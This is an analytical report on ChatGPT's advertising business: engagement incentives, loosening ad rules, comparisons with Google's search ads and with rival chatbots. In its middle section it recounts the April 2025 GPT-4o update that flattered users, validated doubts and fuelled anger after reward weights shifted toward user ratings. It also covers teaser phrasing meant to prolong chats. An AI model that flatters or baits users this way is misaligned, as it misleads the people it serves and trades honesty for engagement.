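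The largest complication is that many answers in the first group will have no ad. If an ad raises the brand's mention rate by two percentage points, but only in the 26% of answers that carry one, the rise across all answers is about half a point, and detecting it takes about 94,000 answers per group. The team should run a pilot to find requests that nearly always trigger the advertiser's ad, then use those requests in both groups. Keeping only the answers with ads would not solve the problem, because the HelloFresh case suggests that ChatGPT's reply affects which ad appears.

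### What the test would miss

Finding no difference would put an upper limit on any influence but would not rule it out. With 6,500 answers per group and mention rates near 20%, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. A smaller effect could still matter to a brand, given how many people use ChatGPT. If the test found a difference, the team would still have to find the cause, since the groups might differ in some way that OpenAI had not disclosed.

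Testing new accounts with memory turned off would not reveal influence that builds up over months of use. Counting brand names would miss answers that leave out complaints about an advertiser, unless the team had listed those complaints beforehand and checked for them. The test would also not measure how an ad changes the way people read an honest answer.

The most serious gap is that comparing accounts with and without ads can't detect the effects of training or instructions shared by every tier. If OpenAI trained a new model partly on what earned money, both groups would use that model. Mentions of meal kits would rise equally in both, so the test would show no difference. Comparing the new model with the previous one would show the rise but not its cause. Outsiders could establish the cause only from OpenAI's records of training and release decisions.

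## Does ad revenue reward keeping people in the conversation?

Outsiders cannot see whether ad income affects how OpenAI trains ChatGPT, but they can examine what advertisers pay the company for. In January OpenAI promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A chatbot can hold people's attention without favouring any advertiser, for example by flattering users or ending each answer in a way that prompts another question.

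OpenAI's launch announcement of 9 February left the promise not to optimize for time spent out of its section on long-term value. But the October 2026 version of OpenAI's help page for users still lists "We don't optimize for time spent" among its principles, along with putting trust and user experience above revenue.

In its March post on the Model Spec, OpenAI uses narrower wording, describing a commitment not to optimize responses for "non-beneficial time-on-site". That would allow it to train ChatGPT to hold longer conversations if it judged them good for the user. The narrower wording is not necessarily a retreat from the January promise, because OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the relevant section of the Spec to September 2025.

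Engagement covers how often people use a product as well as how long. OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users got what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked", and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Someone who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every day spends less time there than someone who uses it for an hour on Sundays, but returns more often. OpenAI could therefore aim for more daily visits without breaking its promise about time.

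A January commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026) singled out OpenAI's promise about time spent in ChatGPT as harder to keep. The way OpenAI earns money from ads helps explain why.

### What an extra conversation earns

Suppose a user has 60 conversations a month, 10% of them carry an ad, the user clicks on 1% of those ads, and each click earns OpenAI $3. The monthly income from that user is:

60 × 0.10 × 0.01 × $3 = $0.18

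These numbers are invented, but the result is realistic. At the December pace, ads bring in about $2.50 a year for each weekly user, or $0.21 a month.

| Change | Conversations | Ads shown | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6.0 | $0.180 |
| 20% more conversations | 72 | 7.2 | $0.216 |
| Ads in 12% of conversations instead of 10% | 60 | 7.2 | $0.216 |
| Both | 72 | 8.6 | $0.259 |

In this example, a small rise in the share of conversations with ads adds as much revenue as 20% more conversations, but OpenAI keeps more of it because extra conversations also add computing costs. The average conversation earns 0.3 cents. If it costs 0.2 cents to run, OpenAI makes 6 cents a month from the user after computing costs. That rises to 7.2 cents with 20% more conversations and to 9.6 cents with the higher share of ads. If each conversation cost 0.4 cents, extra conversations would lose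 money, while showing ads in more of the existing ones would still add revenue. OpenAI does not publish what a conversation costs.

Ads therefore reward conversations about things to buy more than conversation in general. A user who spends two hours on a short story may earn OpenAI nothing, while one who asks for taco recipes, a shopping list and a comparison of grills gives the ad system three chances to show an ad in a few minutes. OpenAI's promise about time spent in ChatGPT does not address this difference, and its promise of answer independence does so only if it is read broadly.

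Some advertisers pay for views instead of clicks, which ties OpenAI's income more closely to how much people use ChatGPT. At the launch price of $60 per thousand views, OpenAI would earn 36 cents from the six ads in the example, whether or not the user clicked.

People on the free plan can also turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may show them a banner when they reach their limit, inviting them to subscribe or turn ads back on. OpenAI discloses the terms and users get something real in return, but the offer comes just when they want to keep talking.

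The reward for small gains could become much larger. OpenAI hopes to earn more than $100 billion from ads in 2030, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions*. That is 33 times the December pace. Even if ChatGPT grew from 1.2 billion weekly users to 3 billion, each user would have to bring in about $33 a year instead of $2.50. The increase could come partly from higher ad prices, which wouldn't require any change in how people use ChatGPT, and partly from more conversations, more ads and more clicks.

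### How subscriptions and sales change the incentive

A flat subscription doesn't directly reward OpenAI for extra use. If someone pays $20 a month, another conversation raises OpenAI's costs without raising its income, so in any single month the most profitable subscribers are those who hardly use the product.

Over a longer period, OpenAI still earns more from subscribers who use ChatGPT regularly, since people who rarely open it have little reason to renew. A subscriber who stays for a year pays $240, compared with $60 for one who cancels after three months. Subscriptions give OpenAI a reason to bring people back, but not to lengthen each visit. Go subscribers pay $8 a month and also see ads, so both the subscription and advertising incentives apply to them.

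Payment per conversion would instead reward OpenAI when users decide to buy. Suppose advertisers paid $60 for each order and 5% of clicks led to one. The user in the example makes 0.06 clicks a month, so the income would again be $0.18 (0.06 × 0.05 × $60). But idle chat would add no income unless it led to an order. OpenAI would gain most by helping a hesitant buyer decide, which might shorten the conversation. The risk would be that ChatGPT recommends a meal kit before the user has considered using the beans at home.

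OpenAI has moved toward this model without fully adopting it. In mid-2026, MediaPost's *OpenAI Betas Conversion Campaigns* reported that the company had tested charging by "cost per acquisition", and that some people described the new campaigns as a way to pay only after a sale. But under the current rules in OpenAI's *Billing & Payment*, advertisers in these campaigns pay for views or clicks.

Those campaigns still make likely buyers more valuable. According to OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, the advertiser sets a maximum bid per conversion, and the system calculates each auction bid from the predicted chance of a conversion. In a simplified example, if the maximum is $60 and a click has a 5% chance of leading to an order, the bid is $3 per click. If a conversation suggests a 10% chance, the bid rises to $6.

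OpenAI steers these advertisers toward paying for views and warns them that paying for clicks "will lower your conversions". It reasons that a person may see an ad, come back later and buy without clicking. That is plausible, but when advertisers pay for views, OpenAI earns money each time it shows the ad, so it earns more when people visit often and see the ad again.

### The update that flattered users

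OpenAI had trouble with engagement long before it sold ads. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot much more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

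OpenAI explained the failure a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, OpenAI scores a model's trial answers by combining several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose, for example, that someone asks about a bad business idea. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, who dislike the news. A flattering answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.9 with users.

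| Weights | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% main signal, 20% user feedback | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 60% main signal, 40% user feedback | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Training with the second set of weights would teach the model to flatter users, even though nobody at the company had asked for that. OpenAI has not published its real weights and said several changes may have combined to cause the problem.

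The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI tried it on a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and those users liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good numbers, and it released the update. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

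The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the test were more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI's post lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but does not mention that HH had improved them.

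After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from March, which Altman also described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones.

Users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o more generally. A Wall Street Journal passage quoted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, attributes the model's popularity largely to comparisons in which users picked the better of two answers. ChatGPT showed these comparisons millions of times a day. Early versions that OpenAI trained heavily on the results did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, so people can prefer a model that is hardly any more capable.

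OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI later committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Blocking releases is the stronger remedy, because long-term satisfaction still measures what users like.

### Targets for daily use

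Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues asked why it would matter. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

That August, OpenAI replaced its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. According to four employees, his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

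This target counts people, not minutes, so it does not contradict the promise OpenAI made three months later. A company spokesperson described the aim as "healthy engagement" and said that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but a flattering model can also raise the return rate, as HH did, so the rate alone does not show that a model is useful.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* summarizes a report in The Information that OpenAI had begun to prioritize engagement measures when tuning finished models. According to the summary, ChatGPT often followed an answer with several suggestions for what to ask next, the goal was to get people to log in daily, and some employees objected. The summary does not name a measure that OpenAI used as a training reward, so it is stronger evidence of pressure on researchers than of a particular training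 method.

Altman's "code red" memo of December 2025 is harder to interpret. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman called for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer. Tangermann takes this to mean that Altman wanted more engagement even if it made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The quoted phrase doesn't necessarily mean that, because user signals can also reveal mistakes. But GPT-4o had already become sycophantic when OpenAI relied too heavily on those signals.

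Heavy use is not always good for people. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The MIT Media Lab cautions that such correlations are not causal, and lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Still, OpenAI has reason not to treat more use as proof of more benefit.

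OpenAI had no ad revenue when it made these decisions, so ad revenue cannot explain them. Competition, investors' expectations and the hope of new subscribers were enough to motivate them. Signs that OpenAI was seeking engagement in 2026 would therefore not prove that ads were the cause. But ads do change the value of free users' time. Before February 2026, another conversation with a free user cost OpenAI money and might at best lead to a subscription later, whereas now it can bring in ad revenue the same day.

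### OpenAI's ranking of trust above revenue

OpenAI's main reply is that revenue is its lowest priority when it makes decisions about ads. According to Stellar Moments' *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's February podcast, Asad Awan said that user trust comes first, then user value, then advertiser value. He gave the example of an ad so well matched that the user buys the product but wonders whether the phone was listening. OpenAI would not accept the ad because the user, despite gaining something useful, has lost some trust.

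If OpenAI applies the ranking strictly, revenue matters only when two options tie on everything above it. But ties will be common if OpenAI's measures miss small differences. Suppose a new version of ChatGPT makes 2% more offers to continue the conversation, earns more, and produces no visible change in trust or in value to users and advertisers. The ranking would favour the new version. After ten such releases, ChatGPT would make 22% more offers, even though no single release had measurably reduced trust.

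The ranking also depends on how OpenAI measures what users value. In the April 2025 test, people preferred HH and came back to it more often, so by those measures choosing HH put users first. The ranking therefore offers little protection against a model that people like for bad reasons, unless someone can reject the model despite its good results.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman's December 2025 memo delayed advertising. The delay shows that OpenAI will postpone revenue for the sake of its product. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would do so to protect users' trust, because the company was responding to rivals and the delay was short.

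Awan's other argument is that OpenAI has several sources of income. When the podcast's host asked whether the separation between ads and answers might weaken as the ad division gained power, Awan replied that ads would never be the only incentive. The figures support this for the company as a whole. A change that raised ad income by 20% would bring in $600 million a year at the December pace. OpenAI would lose as much if the change reduced its other revenue, about $47 billion, by 1.3%.

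The argument is weaker for the free version. Most of OpenAI's other revenue comes from people and businesses that never see an ad, and OpenAI can give them different models. For example, free and Go users did not get GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI introduced it in July 2026. OpenAI could make the free version more engaging or more commercial without changing what its ad-free customers use, although a scandal might still drive some of them away.

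Having varied sources of income also did not prevent the GPT-4o episode, which happened when OpenAI had no ad revenue. The balance of income will shift toward ads if they grow as planned. Stellar Moments suggests that the real test will come in the fifth year, when the ad team may have 500 people and quarterly targets. The former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig has likewise warned that commercial incentives could erode the early safeguards, according to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*.

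### What has happened since the ads began

OpenAI made one change around the launch that went against engagement. On 13 February 2026, four days after the first ads, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite protests from users who found its successor cold. It had announced the removal on 29 January, when its plans for ads were already public. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which it estimated at about 100,000 people. That estimate assumes 100 million daily users, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote of hundreds of millions, so the true number may be several times higher. These were some of ChatGPT's most attached users, and a company that cared only about engagement would have had a reason to keep them happy. But they were a small share of all users, so removing the model put little of ChatGPT's total usage at risk.

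A month later, in its 16 March release notes, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduces "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". This phrasing looks like engagement bait. After a taco recipe, for example, ChatGPT might add, "There's one trick that restaurants use. Want to hear it?" A helpful answer would include the trick. To get it, the user has to send another message, which creates another place for an ad.

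The evidence is mixed. Five weeks after ads began, ChatGPT was using phrases that prolong conversations, but OpenAI publicly acknowledged and reduced them. Ads need not be the cause, since The Information had described repeated follow-up suggestions before ads launched. OpenAI did not say how common the phrases had been, where they came from or whether people used ChatGPT less without them.

In March, OpenAI also published its own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, which includes a rule against sycophancy. It reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, though a small part of this comes from judging old models by new rules. OpenAI says its models still do not fully follow the Spec.

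No one appears to have reported an internal usage target that OpenAI set after the ads began. Weekly users grew from 800 million in November 2025 to more than 1.2 billion in October 2026. That growth raises ad income but does not show whether OpenAI has kept its promise, because it could happen without anyone spending more time in ChatGPT. The average time per user in each tier before and after 9 February would be more useful, but OpenAI has not published it. Even a rise in that average would be hard to interpret, because people also spend more time with a chatbot that has become more helpful.

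## Have the limits around the ads held as the business grew?

Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, expected OpenAI to keep its promises about ads at first and break them later. Outsiders can test this prediction by comparing OpenAI's published ad rules from January and February 2026 with those in force now.

### A warning from a departing researcher

Hitzig worked at OpenAI for two years, on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February, the day the first ads appeared, and explained why in a guest essay in The New York Times. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she does not object to ads in themselves, since models are expensive to run, but is concerned about what users have already told ChatGPT. They have discussed illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs with it, partly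 because they believed it had "no ulterior agenda". CNN (2026) quotes a warning that the technology could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

Hitzig thought the first version of the ads would probably follow OpenAI's principles. She doubted that later versions would, because the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook, which told its early users that they would control their data and vote on its policies. Those commitments did not last, and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, later investigated Facebook's privacy practices.

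OpenAI does not appear to have answered Hitzig directly. The week before she resigned, Altman responded to Super Bowl commercials from Anthropic, a rival AI company, that showed ads interrupting private conversations with a chatbot. He said OpenAI would "obviously never" run ads that way and argued that ads bring AI to people who cannot pay for it. He addressed intrusive ads, but not Hitzig's argument about what happens as the business grows.

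OpenAI wrote in its January post that it would refine how ads appear, but that its commitment to putting users first "won't change". It argued that building its ad platform around its principles from the beginning could align its own incentives with what people want from ChatGPT. Hitzig would reply that the incentive to bend a principle grows with the revenue at stake, no matter when the company adopted the principle.

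A fair test of her prediction has to allow for what OpenAI announced at the start. Both early posts described a trial, and OpenAI said it would add formats and ways to buy ads, so it broke no promise by adding them. But OpenAI also said it would "expand responsibly", which is so vague that it could loosen its limits considerably without contradicting that statement.

### From the most relevant ad to an auction

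In February OpenAI told users that it would show the most relevant ad first, but its auction now counts bids as well.

The old relevance rule cost OpenAI little at launch. If every advertiser pays $60 per thousand showings, OpenAI earns the same from a showing whichever ad it picks. On 5 May OpenAI introduced bidding by the click, which made some ads worth more to it than others, so a strict relevance rule would have meant turning down money. According to OpenAI, most campaigns used bids for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases by the end of August.

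OpenAI had announced in February that it would add "buying models", so bidding was no surprise, but it had not told users that bids would help decide which ad they see. Using bids this way is a reversal, but a mild one, because relevance still counts and the old rule described a test. OpenAI updated the February announcement in March, May and August without changing that rule, so users who look up how ChatGPT chooses ads can still find the earlier description.

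Targeting has changed too. In February OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", and in August it listed custom audiences among its tools for advertisers. In online advertising, a custom audience is usually a group that an advertiser defines with its own data, such as a list of past customers. A meal-kit company could use one to reach people who cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI could still prevent narrow targeting by requiring each group to be large, but custom audiences make the choice of ad depend more on who the user is and less on what they ask.

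OpenAI's advertising staff also take a broad view of which conversations have commercial value. In June an OpenAI executive told AdExchanger that about 20% of users' questions have direct commercial intent, and that a wider set have commercial potential. The executive gave the example of someone who asks when to take the family to the Alps but isn't yet shopping for anything. By the same reasoning, a question about how long cooked beans keep could interest a grocer.

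OpenAI has also tested placements that several advertisers share. According to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*, the test covers a small subset of ads, and advertisers bid for the places in a second-price auction. A user who asks for taco recipes might see ads from a grocer and a meal-kit company in one box. This could help the user compare prices, and it fits OpenAI's early statement that it would add formats. But it also lets OpenAI show more ads without raising the share of answers that carry one, the figure most outside trackers publish.

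### Health, money and the law

OpenAI's clearest reversal concerns which topics ads can appear alongside. In January and February, it said ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April, it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026). Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* compared versions of the policy and found that OpenAI had also added language about approving advertisers in those fields case by case.

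OpenAI revised its ad policy seven times between April and November. In July it clarified which health and financial products were eligible. In mid-August the policy still banned ads for legal advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Before the end of that month, OpenAI permitted them for licensed professionals in the United States.

OpenAI now has separate rules for who can buy ads and where they can appear. Approved American advertisers can promote products such as health insurance, dental services, supplements, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. Outside the United States, OpenAI generally prohibits healthcare ads and requires its approval for financial ones.

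OpenAI decides whether a conversation is suitable for ads by considering its subject, whether that subject is central, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. If someone asks for low-salt dinners for six, an approved company's ad for a blood pressure monitor could now appear below the recipes. If the user adds that their father has just had a heart attack, no ads should appear, because the rules protect conversations about a sensitive health condition in the user's family.

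This distinction is reasonable, since a general question about salt isn't a crisis. But it depends on what the user reveals, and a person who has found a lump may ask what lumps usually mean without mentioning their own. No published audit appears to have measured how often OpenAI's system misjudges such conversations.

OpenAI's February announcement still rules out ads near "health", but the company's help page for users now says "personal health". The added word narrows the limit considerably, because many questions about health don't concern a particular person's illness.

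Not every rule has loosened. OpenAI still bans political ads. Its placement rules now list grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT as situations where ads should not appear. Approved lenders can advertise personal loans, but someone who says they cannot pay the rent should not see those ads, and OpenAI bans ads for debt settlement and credit repair altogether. These rules are much more specific than the February text and partly address Hitzig's concern about intimate conversations.

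The wording of the rule on minors has not changed, but the rule may now protect fewer people. OpenAI says it shows no ads in accounts that it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. Since May, American advertisers have also been able to reach people who are not logged in, and OpenAI has less information from which to predict their age.

In September OpenAI added that it can decline ads that conflict with its "business interests, or competitive position" as well as with its advertising principles. OpenAI can therefore keep products out of the sponsored box to serve its own interests. The clause doesn't concern ChatGPT's answers, and newspapers also refuse ads from competitors.

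### Ads while the user waits

In January OpenAI planned "to start" with ads at the bottom of answers. The first ads had a headline, a short line of text, an image and a link, according to The Keyword. In May OpenAI introduced buttons that invite the user to take a particular action. By 30 October it was rolling out a wider desktop ad and had opened multi-image ads to all advertisers (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*).

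OpenAI made a larger change when it began to show ads while ChatGPT creates an image. It announced this format on 5 October and said the ads would be labelled and separate from the image, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads were live by 10 November. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads*, describes one that appeared under the words "Here's an ad while we create your image" and disappeared when the image was ready.

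Someone who asks ChatGPT for a picture of tacos for a party invitation might see a grocery ad while waiting for it. If OpenAI keeps its pledge, the picture will not include a bottle of the grocer's hot sauce.

The new placement is consistent with the January post, where "to start" implied that more placements would follow. But it is harder to ignore, because someone waiting for an image has little else to look at, whereas a reader can stop before reaching an ad below a recipe. The format also lets OpenAI earn money from the time users spend waiting. A faster image generator would now show each ad for less time, though there is no sign that OpenAI delays images to sell ads, and slow service would annoy users.

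Juozas Kaziukėnas, one of the first people to report the new format, wrote that an ad apparently for pet food appeared in a conversation that had "nothing to do with dogs or pet food". OpenAI had said in January that it planned to show ads when there was a relevant product "based on your current conversation". A single mismatch is weak evidence that it has dropped this condition. The system may have made an error, or it may have personalized the ad based on an interest from an earlier chat.

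### From a dinner recipe to a meal subscription

On 16 September OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, its labelled chatbots for businesses, with selected American advertisers. In OpenAI's demonstration, a dinner recipe led to a meal subscription.

Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, quotes OpenAI's description of how sponsored agents work. A user sees a relevant ad and chooses to start a conversation with the business's agent. They explain what matters to them, ask follow-up questions and, when ready, follow a link to the company's website. OpenAI describes this conversation as distinct from ChatGPT's "independent answers" and separate from the chat where the ad appeared.

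OpenAI could keep every promise along the way, and a user who came for one dinner could still leave with a recurring bill.

OpenAI had announced the idea of Sponsored Agents in the January post, so they are not a reversal. It wrote that users might "soon" be able to ask an ad questions before deciding what to buy, and gave a conversation about holiday cottages in Santa Fe as an example. In April, The Next Web (2026) reported that the advertising technology company Smartly was helping to build conversational ads, and pointed out that the format imitates the conversations people come to ChatGPT for.

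OpenAI's policy also lets it remove ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance, functionality or voice so closely that users could mistake them for part of the product. A Sponsored Agent is in tension with this rule because it is a chatbot inside ChatGPT and shares much of its functionality by design. The label and the separate conversation have to prevent the confusion, and no published study appears to have tested whether they do.

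Sponsored Agents may also fall outside OpenAI's privacy promise. In January the company promised to keep users' "conversations with ChatGPT" private from advertisers, a phrase that may not include conversations with a business's agent. If it doesn't, a meal-kit company might be able to read what a user tells its agent about a child's allergy.

### Which changes were reversals?

The table compares the early terms with those now in force.

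| Subject | January and February 2026 | Now | Did the first posts announce the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of ad | The most relevant ad first | Auction on bids and relevance | They announced new buying models, but not that bids would affect the choice |
| Health, finance and law | No ads near regulated topics such as health | Ads in many such conversations, unless sensitive; approved or licensed advertisers | Only as a general plan to expand |
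| Politics | No ads near political topics | No political ads, and none beside political advocacy or campaigning | Not applicable |
| Audience | Logged-in adults in the US | Also logged-out users in the US; 89 countries | Expansion in general, but not to logged-out users |
| Placement | Below the answer | Also during image generation | Yes, in general terms |
| Advertisers in one placement | Usually one | Several, in a test | Yes, as new formats |
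| Conversations with advertisers | None | Sponsored Agents, in a test | Yes, explicitly |
| Influence on answers | None | None, according to OpenAI | Not applicable |

The changes to ad selection and regulated topics fit Hitzig's prediction best. In both cases OpenAI replaced a simple limit with a more flexible one that allows more revenue. Both changes came within months, while the business was still small by OpenAI's standards.

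Her prediction has not come true for the central promise, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell. In January OpenAI wrote that "ads do not influence" ChatGPT's answers. In August it wrote that "advertising does not influence" them. The later wording is, if anything, broader, because "advertising" can mean the whole business. OpenAI repeated the claim in October when it announced the ads shown during image generation.

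The pledge's unchanged wording is only limited evidence that OpenAI has kept it. OpenAI can keep the wording at no expense, but it would have lost sales by keeping ads away from all health topics. Outsiders also can't see changes to how OpenAI trains its models, though they can see changes to which topics carry ads and what formats the ads take.

### What happened at Google

Google has sold search ads since 2000, so its history shows what can happen to such limits over a much longer period. Its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) that they expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

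Brin and Page gave an example from their own prototype. Its top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They argued that a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They also worried about a less obvious bias, in which a search engine slightly raises the ranking of friendly companies and lowers that of competitors, which they thought would be very hard to detect.

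When Google began selling ads, it kept them apart from its unpaid results and marked them, but the marking became less distinct over time. For years, Google put a coloured background behind the ads at the top of the page. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission warned search companies that the differences between ads and unpaid results had become less noticeable to consumers. Later that year Google replaced the background with a small yellow "Ad" label. In 2016 it made the label green, much like the web addresses beside it. In early 2020 it brought a plain black label to desktop screens and added small icons in the same position on unpaid results. After critics complained that ads and unpaid results now looked alike, Google said it would experiment with the icons.

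Some of Google's changes made its ad labels clearer. In 2022 it began using the word "Sponsored", and in 2025 it started grouping text ads under a larger heading, with a button to hide them. But for much of two decades, the labels became easier to miss while Google could still truthfully say that it labelled its ads. OpenAI's promise that ads are "clearly labeled" leaves room for the same thing to happen, because it doesn't specify a minimum size, a colour or a position for the labels.

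### What the antitrust trial revealed

The US Justice Department sued Google for monopolizing search, and emails released as trial exhibits show the pressure inside the company. In February 2019, executives on the advertising side declared a "code yellow", an internal alarm, because search revenue was falling short. Ben Gomes, who ran search, complained that the search team was "getting too close to the money".

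Gomes also objected to using the number of searches as a target. Engineers could easily raise that number by making the product worse, for example by turning off spelling correction so that people had to search again. The same problem would arise if OpenAI rewarded staff for the number of messages people send, because ending ChatGPT's replies with teasers would raise that number.

In 2020 Google put Prabhakar Raghavan, who had led its advertising business, in charge of search as well. The emails show that a shortfall in ad revenue became a problem for the people who ran search. Keeping the software for ads and search separate would not have prevented this. The emails do not show that engineers carried out the harmful ideas Gomes described, and Google maintains that its ad systems do not affect unpaid results.

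In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. He also found that a 2020 Google study had concluded the company would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. If OpenAI were ever in that position, the argument that biased answers would drive away customers would be much weaker.

Mehta also found that Google had raised ad prices by adjusting its auctions, in steps small enough for advertisers to mistake them for ordinary fluctuations. One method was to increase the runner-up's score so that the winner paid more. In the earlier example, a meal-kit firm with a relevance of 0.8 beat a grocer with a score of 2.0 and paid $2.50 per click. If the platform raised the grocer's score to 2.2, the firm would still win but would pay $2.75. Advertisers, not users, bear the direct cost, but the method shows how a company can change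 a relevance-weighted auction to its own advantage while its public description of the auction remains true.

### Where the comparison with Google fails

The court's ruling concerned contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. The court did not find that Google sold places in its unpaid results or favoured advertisers there. Google's history is therefore evidence that OpenAI's ad labels will become less noticeable and that its ad business will put pressure on the rest of the company. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI will let advertisers influence answers.

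OpenAI also depends less on ads, which bring in 6% or less of its revenue, while Google built its business on search advertising. Mehta found that Google had monopoly power, which helps explain why it could have made its results worse without losing revenue. ChatGPT's users can switch to other chatbots more easily, though stored memories and habit may keep some of them from leaving.

The comparison with Google may be too reassuring in other respects. Google's early ads accompanied a list of links to other people's websites, so a user who distrusted one result could open the next. ChatGPT usually gives one answer in its own words. Brin and Page feared that a small adjustment to a ranking would be hard to detect, but researchers can at least record the order of the links and compare it over time. If ads led ChatGPT to mention meal kits slightly more often in a recipe, researchers would have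 no ranking to compare.

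## What do rival companies do, and who gains from an ad-funded assistant?

People who dislike ads in ChatGPT can switch to another chatbot, but some rivals use advertising too. Anthropic keeps ads out of its chatbot, Claude. Google and Microsoft show ads with AI answers, and Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose ads in its other apps. Each company's policy suits how it already makes money.

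### How the rivals handle ads

The table relies mostly on official documents that Qiu and Mei compared in May 2026.

| Product | Ads with AI answers? | What the company's documents describe | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | No | No sponsored links, advertiser influence or unrequested product placements | October 2026 |
| AI Overviews (Google) | Yes | Ads above, below and, in some countries, inside the AI summary | May 2026 |
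| Gemini app (Google) | None documented | No public description of an ad product | May 2026 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Ads below the answer, with an explanation of how they relate to the chat | May 2026 |
| Meta AI | None disclosed | Chats can affect which ads people see on Meta's platforms | May 2026 |
| Perplexity | No | Product listings that advertisers cannot pay to join | May 2026 |

Google can show ads inside AI Overviews, the summaries it writes above its search results. These ads are closer to the answer than OpenAI's box. Google chooses them using both the search and the text of the summary, according to a Google help page that Ji and colleagues consulted in September. Advertisers' existing search campaigns are eligible, so Google can keep earning from those campaigns as summaries take space from links.

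The Gemini app, a separate chatbot, has no documented ads. That is weaker than a promise not to run them, but Google's search income makes it easier for the company to wait. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought OpenAI had introduced ads early, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

Microsoft's system comes closest to OpenAI's. It uses the whole conversation in a session to trigger an ad, and Microsoft also says that ads do not influence Copilot's answers. Like Google, Microsoft fills the ad space from campaigns that advertisers already run with it.

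Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to target ads. Someone who asks for taco recipes might later see a grocery ad on Instagram. The answer can be free of ads, and the user may not connect the later ad with the conversation. A promise like OpenAI's would not cover this, because no ad has influenced the answer. In September 2026 Meta also introduced paid bundles with higher limits on some AI features, so it now has subscription income from AI to protect.

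Perplexity, which used to sell sponsored follow-up questions, now lets Americans buy products inside its search service. It says an algorithm ranks the listings. A company that handles purchases can have a financial interest in what people buy, even if it sells no ads.
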